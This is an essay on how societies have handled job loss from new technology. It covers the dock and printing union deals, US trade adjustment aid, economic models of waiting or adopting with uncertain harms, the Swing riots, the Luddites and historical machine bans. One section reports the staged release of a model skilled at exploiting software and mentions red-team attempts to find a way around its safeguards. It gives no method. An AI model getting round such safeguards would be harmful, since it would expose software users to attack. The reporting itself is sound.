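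Containers put the bargain to a harder test. The 1966 renewal raised the employers' payment to $6.9 million a year and the retirement payment to $13,000, but it dropped the wage guarantee, which dockworkers had not needed until then. They needed it soon afterwards, when hours worked fell from 24.3 million in 1969 to 13.7 million in 1973. In 1971–72 they struck for 134 days, largely over containers and guaranteed pay. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969 — July 1975* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) reports that the settlement restored a guarantee, of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men, and that employers agreed in 1973 to reduce the workforce only by attrition.

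Even so, the registered workforce on the Pacific coast fell by only 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381, without layoffs. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where dockworkers resisted change more, it fell by 35 percent, from 27,998 to 18,197. These counts come from a book by Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, which Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) summarises. The comparison is suggestive, but trade with Asia was booming and the Vietnam War added cargo, so the Pacific ports would probably have done better in any case.

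The fund covered only men who were fully registered when the agreement was signed. Just before signing, the two sides had created a class of partly registered "B-men", who got the jobs that fully registered men had turned down. San Francisco took on 743 of them in 1959, about 60 percent of them young Black men. B-men had to be available at least 70 percent of the time but could not vote in the union. About 2,000 B-men along the coast, and another 10,000 or so casual workers, therefore had no vote on the contract.

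Stan Weir was one of 82 B-men who lost their registration in San Francisco in 1963. In *B Men and Automation* (1967), he complained that the men who stood to collect from the fund handled little more than half of the cargo that paid for it. He also cited union figures showing that accidents rose by 20 percent in the contract's first year. Weir was not neutral, but the agreement confirms that it excluded men like him. The dismissed men fought in the courts until the US Supreme Court declined to hear their case in January 1981.

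San Francisco itself received nothing from the fund. Container traffic went to Oakland, which had more space and better rail links, and by the mid-1970s shipping companies had largely abandoned San Francisco's piers.

### The New York printers

New York's newspaper printers held out for longer. Their strike in the winter of 1962–63 closed seven papers for 114 days, and Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) says it helped put four of them out of business. When the New York Post later tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer rather than pay, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

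Opponents of delay have this kind of episode in mind. The union was not asking for time to adjust, and a newspaper in financial trouble went without a machine that would have cut its costs. But the incident also shows that a claim for compensation can block adoption if the sum demanded is high enough.

By 1974 the printers had much less power. They struck the Daily News that May, but the paper could print two million copies a day without them. Yet in July their leader, Bertram Powers, secured an eleven-year contract with the Times, the News and other papers. According to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*, the contract let publishers automate typesetting and gave 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, what amounted to job security. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the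 contract by 1,009 to 41. It isn't obvious why the publishers conceded so much, though the memory of 1963 was probably one reason.

The Times set its last issue in hot metal on 2 July 1978, almost four years after the deal. In a 1981 interview, History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, the Daily News printer Helen Zalph described the results. The composing room had half as many printers as when the new system began and was doing almost double the work. Zalph was still guaranteed work for as long as she wanted it, but she said the job had lost its skill because "you let the computer do it all".

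If the halving took the seven years from 1974, between 9 and 10 percent of the remaining printers left each year. The publishers had adopted the technology at once and let the workforce shrink gradually, so readers and advertisers didn't have to wait. They compensated printers by keeping them on the payroll when they were no longer needed, rather than through a large fund like the one on the docks. A cash settlement might have been cheaper overall, because it would have freed younger printers to do useful work elsewhere, but it would not have given them the security of a job for life.

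A young New Yorker who might have become a printer in 1980 got neither the job nor compensation. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) found the same pattern in several New York trades, including printing, garment-making and the docks, between the mid-1950s and the late 1960s. Unions had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar work for the next generation.

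Whether that is unjust depends on what the money is for. A payment for a lost career should go to people who had one, so it was reasonable for the printers' guarantee to cover only the printers of 1974. Excluding the B-men is harder to defend, because they were already on the docks and did much of the heaviest work.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Dockworkers and printers negotiated with employers who wanted their consent. Most displaced workers have no such employer, so their compensation has to come from a government. The longest American trial of this approach concerns imports rather than machines, but both enrich the country and ruin some people in it.

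Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 as part of a package to win union support for lower tariffs (Aho and Bayard, 1984, *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance*). Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay workers up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, with 26 more weeks for those in training. To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Leibenluft records that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years. By the 1970s, union members were calling the programme "burial insurance".

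Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Later governments expanded the programme again, but it lapsed in 2022 when Congress failed to renew it.

Take-up of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers displaced by trade, was lowest relative to need when need was greatest. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

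Evidence is mixed on whether US Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it reached. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from freer trade. Participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers after four years, but they had lost income while they trained. The study covered the Great Recession, and four years may be too short to judge retraining.

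A later study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018), followed workers for longer and better accounted for differences between people who apply for help and people who don't. Hyman used the fact that some government investigators approve far more petitions than others, so chance partly decided who entered the programme. According to Leibenluft, workers gave up about $10,000 in income during training and then earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where training was short. Hyman's method is more convincing than a comparison of participants with other jobless workers, so the programme probably did help many of those who took part.

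Wage insurance, a smaller part of the programme, has perhaps the best record. It paid workers over 50 part of the difference between their old wage and a lower one in a new job. A comparison of workers just above and just below that age found that it raised earnings by a total of $18,000 over four years and brought the government more revenue than it cost.

Wage insurance also addresses the main way displaced workers lose money. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, most of their losses come from taking lower-paid jobs afterwards, which ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, and US retraining budgets are too small to make up much of the difference.

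Leibenluft supports helping displaced workers but calls the programme a failure because it didn't reach most of the people it was meant to help. Applicants had to meet a legal definition of harm from trade, and opponents worried constantly about paying the wrong people. Funding depended on whichever trade bill was before Congress. Workers had already lost their jobs by the time they applied, so they had little bargaining power left.

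Compensation seems to have had some political effect where people received it. Leibenluft cites the political scientist Yotam Margalit's finding that, in the 2004 election, job losses to foreign competition hurt the governing party more in areas where officials had denied more applications for help. Other researchers found fewer requests for tariff protection in counties with a record of successful applications. These findings partly support the view that compensating people makes them less inclined to block change, though promising compensation and then refusing it may be worse than promising nothing.

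### If the promised money doesn't arrive

Gradualists can reply that the winners in Kaldor's argument rarely compensate the losers. A worker whose job lasts another five years gets a weekly wage without having to apply for it, while compensation depends on a future Congress keeping the promise. Leibenluft adds that politicians used Trade Adjustment Assistance as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some job losses.

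Private promises can fail too. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company decided to move its Brooklyn factory to Virginia, and the union secured a verbal agreement on severance, early retirement and relocation money. The union went on campaigning against the move, and the company refused to put the agreement in writing unless it stopped. Workers occupied the plant to force the company to sign, but three weeks later it withdrew the offer. Freeman reports a union survey that found 74 percent of respondents still out of work six months after the closure. (The cause was relocation rather than a machine, but the workers' position was much the same.)

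Defenders of compensation have a good answer to part of this objection. The dock fund and the printers' guarantee were enforceable because the unions got written terms before they gave up their power to obstruct. A government could likewise set up the payments, and the revenue for them, before a technology spreads. Payments could start automatically when someone loses a job, with no need to prove the cause. Leibenluft recommends much of this: guaranteed funding, fast payment and a higher floor of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who suffer unusual harm.

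Delay also depends on political promises. A government that can't be trusted to keep paying compensation may also fail to lift a restriction after five years as promised. Displaced workers would suffer if the compensation stopped, whereas a restriction that was never lifted would leave everyone with the old technology indefinitely.

But the workers who won the best-paid bargains were those who could block or disrupt the new methods. Advocates of adopting at once see that power as a source of capture, yet without it the dockworkers and printers might have received no more than the applicants of the 1960s did. Good intentions were not enough to secure compensation in 1962, so anyone who wants to remove the power to obstruct has to explain what else will make the winners pay.

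AI makes it harder to decide whom to compensate. Leibenluft expects it to affect jobs across many industries, and thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. Yet the Hamilton Project (2023) found that long-term losses are usually small for low-wage workers and large for well-paid workers with long service. Full compensation would therefore pay the most to people who had earned the most. Equal support for everyone would be cheaper and simpler to run, but a 50-year-old who had spent a career in a well-paid job would still bear most of their loss.

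## The case for waiting only in order to learn

A government can't plan a gradual transition or a compensation scheme very well if it doesn't know whom a technology will harm. Some people therefore accept delay only if it produces knowledge that can still change the decision. They would not hold back a machine to let workers reach retirement first, and they would lift a restriction once it stopped producing new knowledge.

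The argument applies to technologies that clearly do a job better but have uncertain side effects. For example, an AI system may draft contracts more cheaply than junior lawyers, but nobody knows whether firms that stop hiring juniors will run short of senior lawyers in fifteen years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University in England, wrote of new technology that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*. By the time a technology's harm is visible, he argued, people have built their firms, careers and habits around it.

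Waiting doesn't solve this problem if the harm becomes visible only through use. Collingridge's own remedies focused more on limiting the cost of mistakes. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose faults are quick to discover and inexpensive to correct. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred technologies with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. He also advised against decisions that can't be made in small steps. A bank following this advice might automate three branches and keep experienced clerks in the rest, so that it could reverse the change.

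### When a year's wait pays

Suppose that adopting a technology now brings a gain of *b* in the first year, with a chance *p* that it also causes an irreversible loss of *D*. Waiting a year gives up *b* but reveals whether the loss would happen. If the technology turns out to be safe, the later gains are the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Waiting is better if

*b* < *p* × *D*.

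With *b* = 10, *p* = 0.1 and *D* = 200, waiting gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20, so waiting is better. It would no longer be better if the chance of harm fell to 5 percent or the loss fell to 100.

A year of study is rarely conclusive. If it would detect a real danger only with probability *q*, and firms go ahead when it finds nothing, waiting is better only if *b* < *q* × *p* × *D*. In the example, the study needs more than a 50 percent chance of detecting a real danger. With a 40 percent chance, it avoids an expected loss of 8, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting.

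The result also changes if firms can undo the harm. Suppose they can drop the technology after a bad first year, which limits the loss to 30. The expected loss is then 3, and they should adopt at once. A very large one-year loss could still justify waiting. A change that an employer can easily reverse may be harder for its staff to reverse. An office can cancel a software subscription in an afternoon, but the clerks it dismissed may have moved away or taken worse jobs.

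If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, *q* is zero. Waiting a year then forgoes a gain of 10 and leaves the chance of harm at 10 percent. A trial makes more sense. If a tenth of firms adopt the technology for a year, with a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the risk, they gain 1 and face an expected loss of 2. The net expected loss is 1, compared with 10 if every firm adopted it. But this works only if a small trial reveals what everyone needs to know.

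### Faster growth and slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may carry a hidden danger that leads to a disaster at some unknown date. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage, which could be mass unemployment, disinformation or cyberattacks, and some sectors can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that the danger doesn't exist.

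A planner should move a sector to the new technology only when

gain per year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the danger exists, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if the danger exists, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss is the present value of all later damage and forgone output. The condition is the waiting rule with *μ* × *λ* × *η* in place of *p*.

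In their main example, the danger exists with a probability of 20 percent, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new one:

| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
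|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| After 30 years | 29% | 14% |
| After 40 years | 78% | 30% |
| Every sector | Year 43 | Year 59 |

The faster technology gets slightly more use in the first two decades because its advantage over the old one develops sooner. After that it should spread more slowly, even though it is better, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of it.

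This result depends heavily on how much the planner cares about the distant future. The example discounts future gains and losses by 4 percent a year. If damage grows by 3.8 percent a year, its discounted value hardly shrinks from one year to the next, and damage that lasts forever counts as 500 times the first year's. At 2.6 percent growth, the multiple is about 71. With a discount rate of 6 percent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth calls for faster adoption in sectors where the possible damage is small compared with output.

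The advice on the order of adoption seems more robust. Sectors where the technology could do the least damage meet the condition first, so they should adopt first. Unregulated firms may choose a different order because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. A social media company, for instance, might profit from AI-made disinformation that harms everyone else. A uniform tax on the technology would slow all firms without changing the order in which they adopt it.

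Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors adopt freely and the others wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some version of it is always better than no regulation. To design one, a regulator would need to know roughly which sectors are risky, which is part of what it is waiting to learn. By the same logic, a regulator concerned about jobs might start with occupations whose workers can most easily find other work.

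### Learning through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many firms use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely, but they concede that people might also learn from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls their assumption "lab learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces it with learning by doing and often reaches the opposite recommendation. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a real harm in the first equals the level of adoption, so 30 percent adoption gives a 30 percent chance and full adoption makes discovery certain.

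Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 50 in each. Adopting it for one period has an expected value of 10 minus 15, or -5. But full adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful. Firms then stop if it is, and continue if it isn't, gaining another 10. Since there is a 70 percent chance that they continue, the second period is worth 7, and adopting at once is worth 2 overall. Waiting would gain nothing, because it would not reveal whether AI is harmful.

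If firms can't reverse their decision, someone who thinks AI is probably worthwhile should become more cautious, much as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but someone who thinks it is probably harmful may want to allow some use to find out whether it is.

Gans accepts that testing before release works well for products such as drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A test in schools might show that AI makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, includes the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. That seems right, since employers usually find out which jobs they can do without when they reorganise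 the work.

Even when a technology is in use, though, its effects on displaced workers may take years to appear. Feigenbaum and Gross found some of the harm to AT&T's telephone operators in census records from a decade later, and a one-year trial would have missed it. Gans's model favours wide adoption partly because it assumes that learning increases with the number of users, but a trial in a few hundred firms could probably detect a large fall in hiring at those firms. It couldn't show what happens to wages when most employers in a city adopt at once, so a trial across a whole city or region would be more useful for that. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended small experiments over a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them.

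In Gans's model, compensation such as spending on social security and education reduces the damage that AI would do, so a government that plans to spend more on it has less need to learn first, whether by rushing or by waiting.

### The staged release of Claude Mythos

Governments and firms can release a technology to a limited group instead of releasing it to everyone or keeping it in the laboratory. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic was worried about cyberattacks rather than jobs, but the same method could be used for either.

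The first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. They could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Wider access would depend on whether Anthropic could build sufficient safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes.

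Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. They also learned that the main difficulty was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic estimated in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to write patches. A laboratory test could have measured how well the model finds flaws, but not how quickly volunteers could fix them.

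The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic said that publishing unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a fair reason, but it meant that outsiders had to take much of the evidence on trust, which regulators can't do when making a decision.

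On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Separate AI systems screened for dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general way around these safeguards, although a British government institute had made some progress towards one. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.

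Days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline. On 26 June the government let a small group use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limited its own new model to government-approved customers. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic later restored both of its models. A company can evidently withdraw a model within days, but it can't undo a break-in already carried out with it, so it makes sense to be more careful about the first users than about later ones.

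Staging can't buy unlimited time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. After that, holding back its own model would protect far fewer people. (The company has also postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, but that slows development rather than adoption.)

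The choice of first users also limits what anyone learns. Giving security teams at large organisations early access could show how many flaws the model finds, but not what happens to bookkeepers when small firms start using it. To learn about job displacement, a government would have to stage access by occupation or region and follow the workers for years.

### Four questions of fact

The three camps disagree partly about values, such as how much a lost career should count against cheaper goods. Much of the rest of their disagreement is about four questions that evidence can help answer.

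- **Does blocking machines keep the peace?** Dimon's case for phasing in driverless trucks assumes that sudden layoffs cause unrest and that a slower pace would prevent it.
- **Does a slower pace spare workers?** Gradualists expect people to retire or retrain in the extra time. If most of them lose the same jobs a few years later and are no better prepared, money would help them more.
- **Do temporary delays end?** A pause for learning is worth its cost only if someone lifts the restriction once the evidence is in, and a group that benefits from the restriction will try to keep it.
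- **Can one country or company hold back alone?** If its rivals go ahead, it may miss the gains and suffer some of the harm anyway, though it can also learn from their mistakes.

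## Whether machines caused unrest and blocking them kept the peace

There is good evidence that machines have caused disorder by suddenly taking away people's work. It is much harder to show that holding machines back prevents disorder, because governments and employers who did so usually did something else at the same time, such as raising wages or sending in soldiers.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

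From August 1830, farm workers across southern and eastern England burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines. They signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties and calls this the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

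A threshing machine separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done this by hand with a flail, earning up to half of their winter income from it. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

Nobody had kept a register of the machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, usually farm sale notices or manufacturers' lists of customers. They added machines from county farming surveys and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

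That gap alone doesn't show that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both. To address this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work. Clay therefore made a farmer less likely to buy a machine, but there is no obvious other way it would have affected riots. Parishes with more clay were similar to others in population density, spending on poor relief and unrest before 1830. Yet parishes entirely on heavy clay had half as many machines as parishes with no heavy clay, and were less than half as likely to have riots.

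By this method, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots. That number is too high to take literally, because the data contain about 600 machines, which at that rate would account for more than 3,800 riots, well above the total that took place. The estimate is probably inflated because most machines never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If the same share of machines is missing from the records everywhere, the true effect would be less than one riot per machine. That would still be large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish, but the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

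Machines were only one cause of the riots. The harvest had been poor, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived, and parishes near the first riot were more likely to have one too. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or some sheep.

Machines were less closely associated with riots where other work was nearby. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, and found the association a third as strong in the closer half. They call this result suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on half the sample and they had to use simple correlations. But it fits where the riots happened. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, found that by 1815 threshing machines were standard on most large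 grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland, yet the riots of 1830 were mainly in the south and east.

The pace of adoption seems to have mattered less. The threshing machine, which Andrew Meikle invented in 1786, spread slowly until about 1810. The historical geographer Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, points out that in many places farmers had used threshing machines for decades without collective opposition before rioters attacked them in 1830. Southern labourers had a long time to adjust, but there was little other winter work within reach. A gradualist could fairly reply that nobody had planned this slow spread or used the time to help anyone.

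In a summary for the LSE's business blog, Caprettini and Voth recommend safety nets and alternative employment "instead of constraining the pace of technology adoption". Voth told the American Economic Association that societies should adopt the technology and make sure that people "don't lose out too much". Their findings support the advice about alternative employment fairly directly. The advice about safety nets goes further than the evidence, because England already had poor relief in 1830 and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to test how much discontent with it contributed to the riots.

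### After farmers put the machines away

Some farmers had limited their use of threshing machines before anyone rioted. Collins quotes one in Northamptonshire who disliked the slowness of the flail but lived in a parish that was always short of work, and so used a machine only when his men preferred to do something else. Employers like him had a financial reason to slow adoption as well as a charitable one. Local ratepayers, including farmers, paid for the relief of unemployed labourers, so a farmer who saved money on threshing lost part of it to higher relief payments.

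After the riots, many more farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers, some because their landlords told them to. If machines were the grievance, this should have made the countryside calmer.

Blocking threshing machines kept the peace only in part. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing*, traced protests in Kent, Sussex, Surrey and Hampshire until the end of 1833. Machine-breaking almost stopped, with a few attacks in the summer of 1831 and one in the next two years. But arson was far more common in 1831 than in any year before the Swing riots, including years of near-famine. At Fareham in February 1831, someone burned the property of a farmer named Godwin, who had long since stopped using his threshing machine.

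However, keeping a machine could evidently still bring trouble. At Barham in Kent, labourers destroyed a threshing machine belonging to a farmer named Harvey in July 1831, nine months after machine-breakers had first targeted him. Giving up a machine was easier than resolving labourers' other grievances, but it did not settle the quarrel over wages. Farmers had agreed to higher pay in the autumn of 1830, and in several parishes they cut it again within months. Labourers also resented migrant harvest workers and the farmers who let those migrants mow wheat with scythes, which took fewer workers than sickles.

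The withdrawal of the machines also coincided with severe repression. Courts in five counties heard 992 cases between December 1830 and January 1831. By Griffin's account, they sentenced 227 people to death, though few were hanged, and transported 359 to Australia. Troops stayed in many towns. Fear of the courts could explain the end of machine-breaking just as well as the absence of machines. Labourers too afraid to gather in daylight could still set fires at night.

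Making concessions after a riot, such as withdrawing a machine, also teaches people that rioting works. When parish leaders at Guilden Morden in Cambridgeshire met the morning after a fire to discuss raising wages, an overseer from a neighbouring parish urged them not to do it then, because it would be "a bonus for such wickedness".

The best evidence for the gradualists comes from after 1835, when threshing machines spread faster and no second Swing followed. Collins links this to rising demand for labour on farms and, from 1850, to the growing number of workers leaving the countryside. Many employers remained cautious into the 1860s, and some threshed only their wheat by machine and kept the flail for barley, which took more labour. Machines returned as the need for hand threshers declined, so the delay looks successful. But the farmers of 1831 had not planned this, and the delay worked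 because the economy grew. The harsher poor law of 1834 may also have helped by making it cheaper for a farmer to keep a man on than to pay for him and his family in the workhouse.

### The Luddites

The first demands of the Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, were mostly about pay and who could do the work, although their name now stands for hostility to technology. The unrest began in Nottinghamshire among workers who knitted stockings on frames, which their trade had used for about two centuries. They wanted fair prices, wages in cash rather than goods, and an end to hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also objected to wide frames, on which employers made cheap stockings of poor quality.

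In February 1811 the knitters removed essential wires from the frames and left them in churches as leverage, according to Griffin. When employers did not give way, the knitters broke about 60 frames on the night of 11 March. A public meeting later that month resolved to restore the old piece rates, which quietened most of the knitters for some time, though no employer had given up a machine. By the autumn trade had worsened and employers were using more wide frames, which let them replace men with lower-paid women. At Bulwell in November, attackers destroyed every wide frame in one hosier's house and left the ordinary ones alone.

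In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machine itself. They were skilled men who trimmed the surface of finished cloth by hand, and shearing frames did the same job with much less labour. In the spring of 1812, croppers destroyed frames around Huddersfield and Leeds, and about 300 people attacked a large mill near Wakefield. Soldiers drove off attackers at William Cartwright's mill, and two Luddites died. Croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.

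Parliament had already sided with employers. In 1809 it repealed the old law against employing unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades, and it gave no real help to weavers who petitioned for protection, although one petition supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. In 1812 it raised the maximum penalty for breaking frames from fourteen years' transportation to death. The government sent about 12,000 troops, by the usual estimate, into the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men.

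Organised attacks in Yorkshire largely ended after that, and the mills kept their machines. Force can therefore keep order without slowing a technology. But it was slow to work even in 1812. The troops in Nottingham didn't stop frame-breaking nearby, because the knitters switched to smaller groups and more remote villages. Attacks also continued for some weeks after Parliament introduced the death penalty. The quiet that followed was temporary, and rioters broke machines again in the depression of 1816, in Lancashire in 1826 after a financial crisis, and on farms in 1830. Since all these outbreaks came in bad years, a government worried about unrest should probably watch the state of trade as closely as the number of machines.

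Earlier textile riots did slow some machines. When spinning jennies, which spin several threads at once, arrived around Blackburn and Bolton in 1768 and 1769, workers burned them, but soon accepted them because the growing cotton industry employed the people the machines displaced. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s. After strikes and arson in Wiltshire in 1802, most clothiers there did without new cloth-finishing machines for several years. These owners deliberately delayed better technology to avoid further violence. But rioters had forced the delay on them, so it can't show what an orderly delay, agreed in advance, would have achieved.

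### Rulers who refused machines

The cases in which a ruler seems to have prevented unrest by refusing a machine are mostly older, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

The Roman biographer Suetonius writes that an engineer offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns to the Capitol. Vespasian rewarded the engineer but declined to use the device, saying that he had to be allowed to feed the common people. Suetonius wrote about forty years after Vespasian's death and had worked in the imperial administration, so the story may well be true. It fits the definition of deliberate slowing almost perfectly, but it is a single anecdote, and Suetonius does not report that anyone had threatened to riot.

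William Lee, an English clergyman, invented the stocking frame in 1589 and failed to get a patent from Elizabeth I. In popular accounts, she tells him that the machine would ruin her poor subjects by taking away their work. The speech comes from histories of the trade written more than two hundred years later, so its wording is unreliable. Refusing the patent denied Lee a monopoly but left others free to build frames, so it did not amount to a ban. The hosiery trade was using the frames by the early 1600s, and the Luddites later worked on and broke machines descended from them.

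Bans on the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, are better documented because governments issued them as public decrees. Karl Marx listed many of them in *Capital* (1867). The town council of Leiden prohibited the loom after ribbon weavers rioted, the Dutch government restricted it until 1661, Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 extended the ban to all of Germany. The best-known part of the story, that the authorities in Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned, has the weakest evidence because it comes from an Italian book printed in 1636, about fifty years after the supposed murder.

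The decrees show that officials wanted to stop the loom, but not that they succeeded or that a ban kept the peace. The emperor had to renew the German ban in 1719, which suggests that people were ignoring it. London weavers spent four days in 1675 breaking and burning similar new looms, which makes Leiden's fear of disorder believable. But a fair test would compare records of riots in several towns with and without bans.

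### Frey's technology trap

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey built such cases into a general theory in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Before the industrial revolution, Frey argues, a ruler had little to gain from a machine that replaced workers and a good deal to lose if those workers revolted. Rulers therefore often blocked such machines, and living standards hardly grew. Britain escaped the trap when merchants and manufacturers gained political influence and the government came to fear falling behind foreign rivals more than it feared riots at home. (Some rulers elsewhere went on blocking railways and factories well into the nineteenth century.)

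Frey distinguishes machines that replace workers from machines that help them produce more, and expects people to resist mainly the first kind. The treatment of the Luddites fits this account of Britain well. If the theory is right about the earlier period, blocking machines may have kept some rulers safe while also keeping nearly everyone poor.

The difficulty is that the theory depends on motives. Many of the bans came from towns with strong guilds, associations that legally controlled who could practise a trade. Guild members stood to lose money if an outsider could make the same goods more cheaply. They did not have to threaten a riot to get a ban, because they often sat on the town council or influenced it. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that European guilds mainly served their own members at the expense of customers and people they shut out. On that reading, a council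 that spoke of the poor or of public order may just have been protecting the incomes of people it knew.

It is hard to tell whether a ban was meant to keep the peace or to protect incomes, since people who riot over a machine usually do so because it threatens their income. How long the ban lasted gives some indication of the motive. A council that feared unrest among ribbon weavers had reason to protect those already working, and could have relaxed the rule as they retired. Saxony did not openly allow the ribbon loom until 1765, eighty years after the imperial edict, when the weavers of 1685 were all dead. By then the ban was protecting the trade rather than the people the loom had first threatened to displace, which looks like capture by the trade, whatever the original motive was.

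Two knitters' disputes in England also support the objection to Frey, because keeping new machines out would not have met the knitters' demands. In London in the 1710s, knitters smashed a type of frame that had been in use for a century because masters were taking on more apprentices than the rules allowed. In Nottingham in 1779, after Parliament rejected a bill to regulate wages and apprenticeship, knitters destroyed about 300 frames belonging to a manufacturer who had given evidence against them.

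### Robots and votes

In rich democracies, people who lose work to machines now rarely riot, and economists have looked for their discontent in election results. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared American local labour markets in the 2016 presidential election. They found significantly higher support for Donald Trump in places more exposed to industrial robots, even after controlling for other explanations such as offshoring and import competition.

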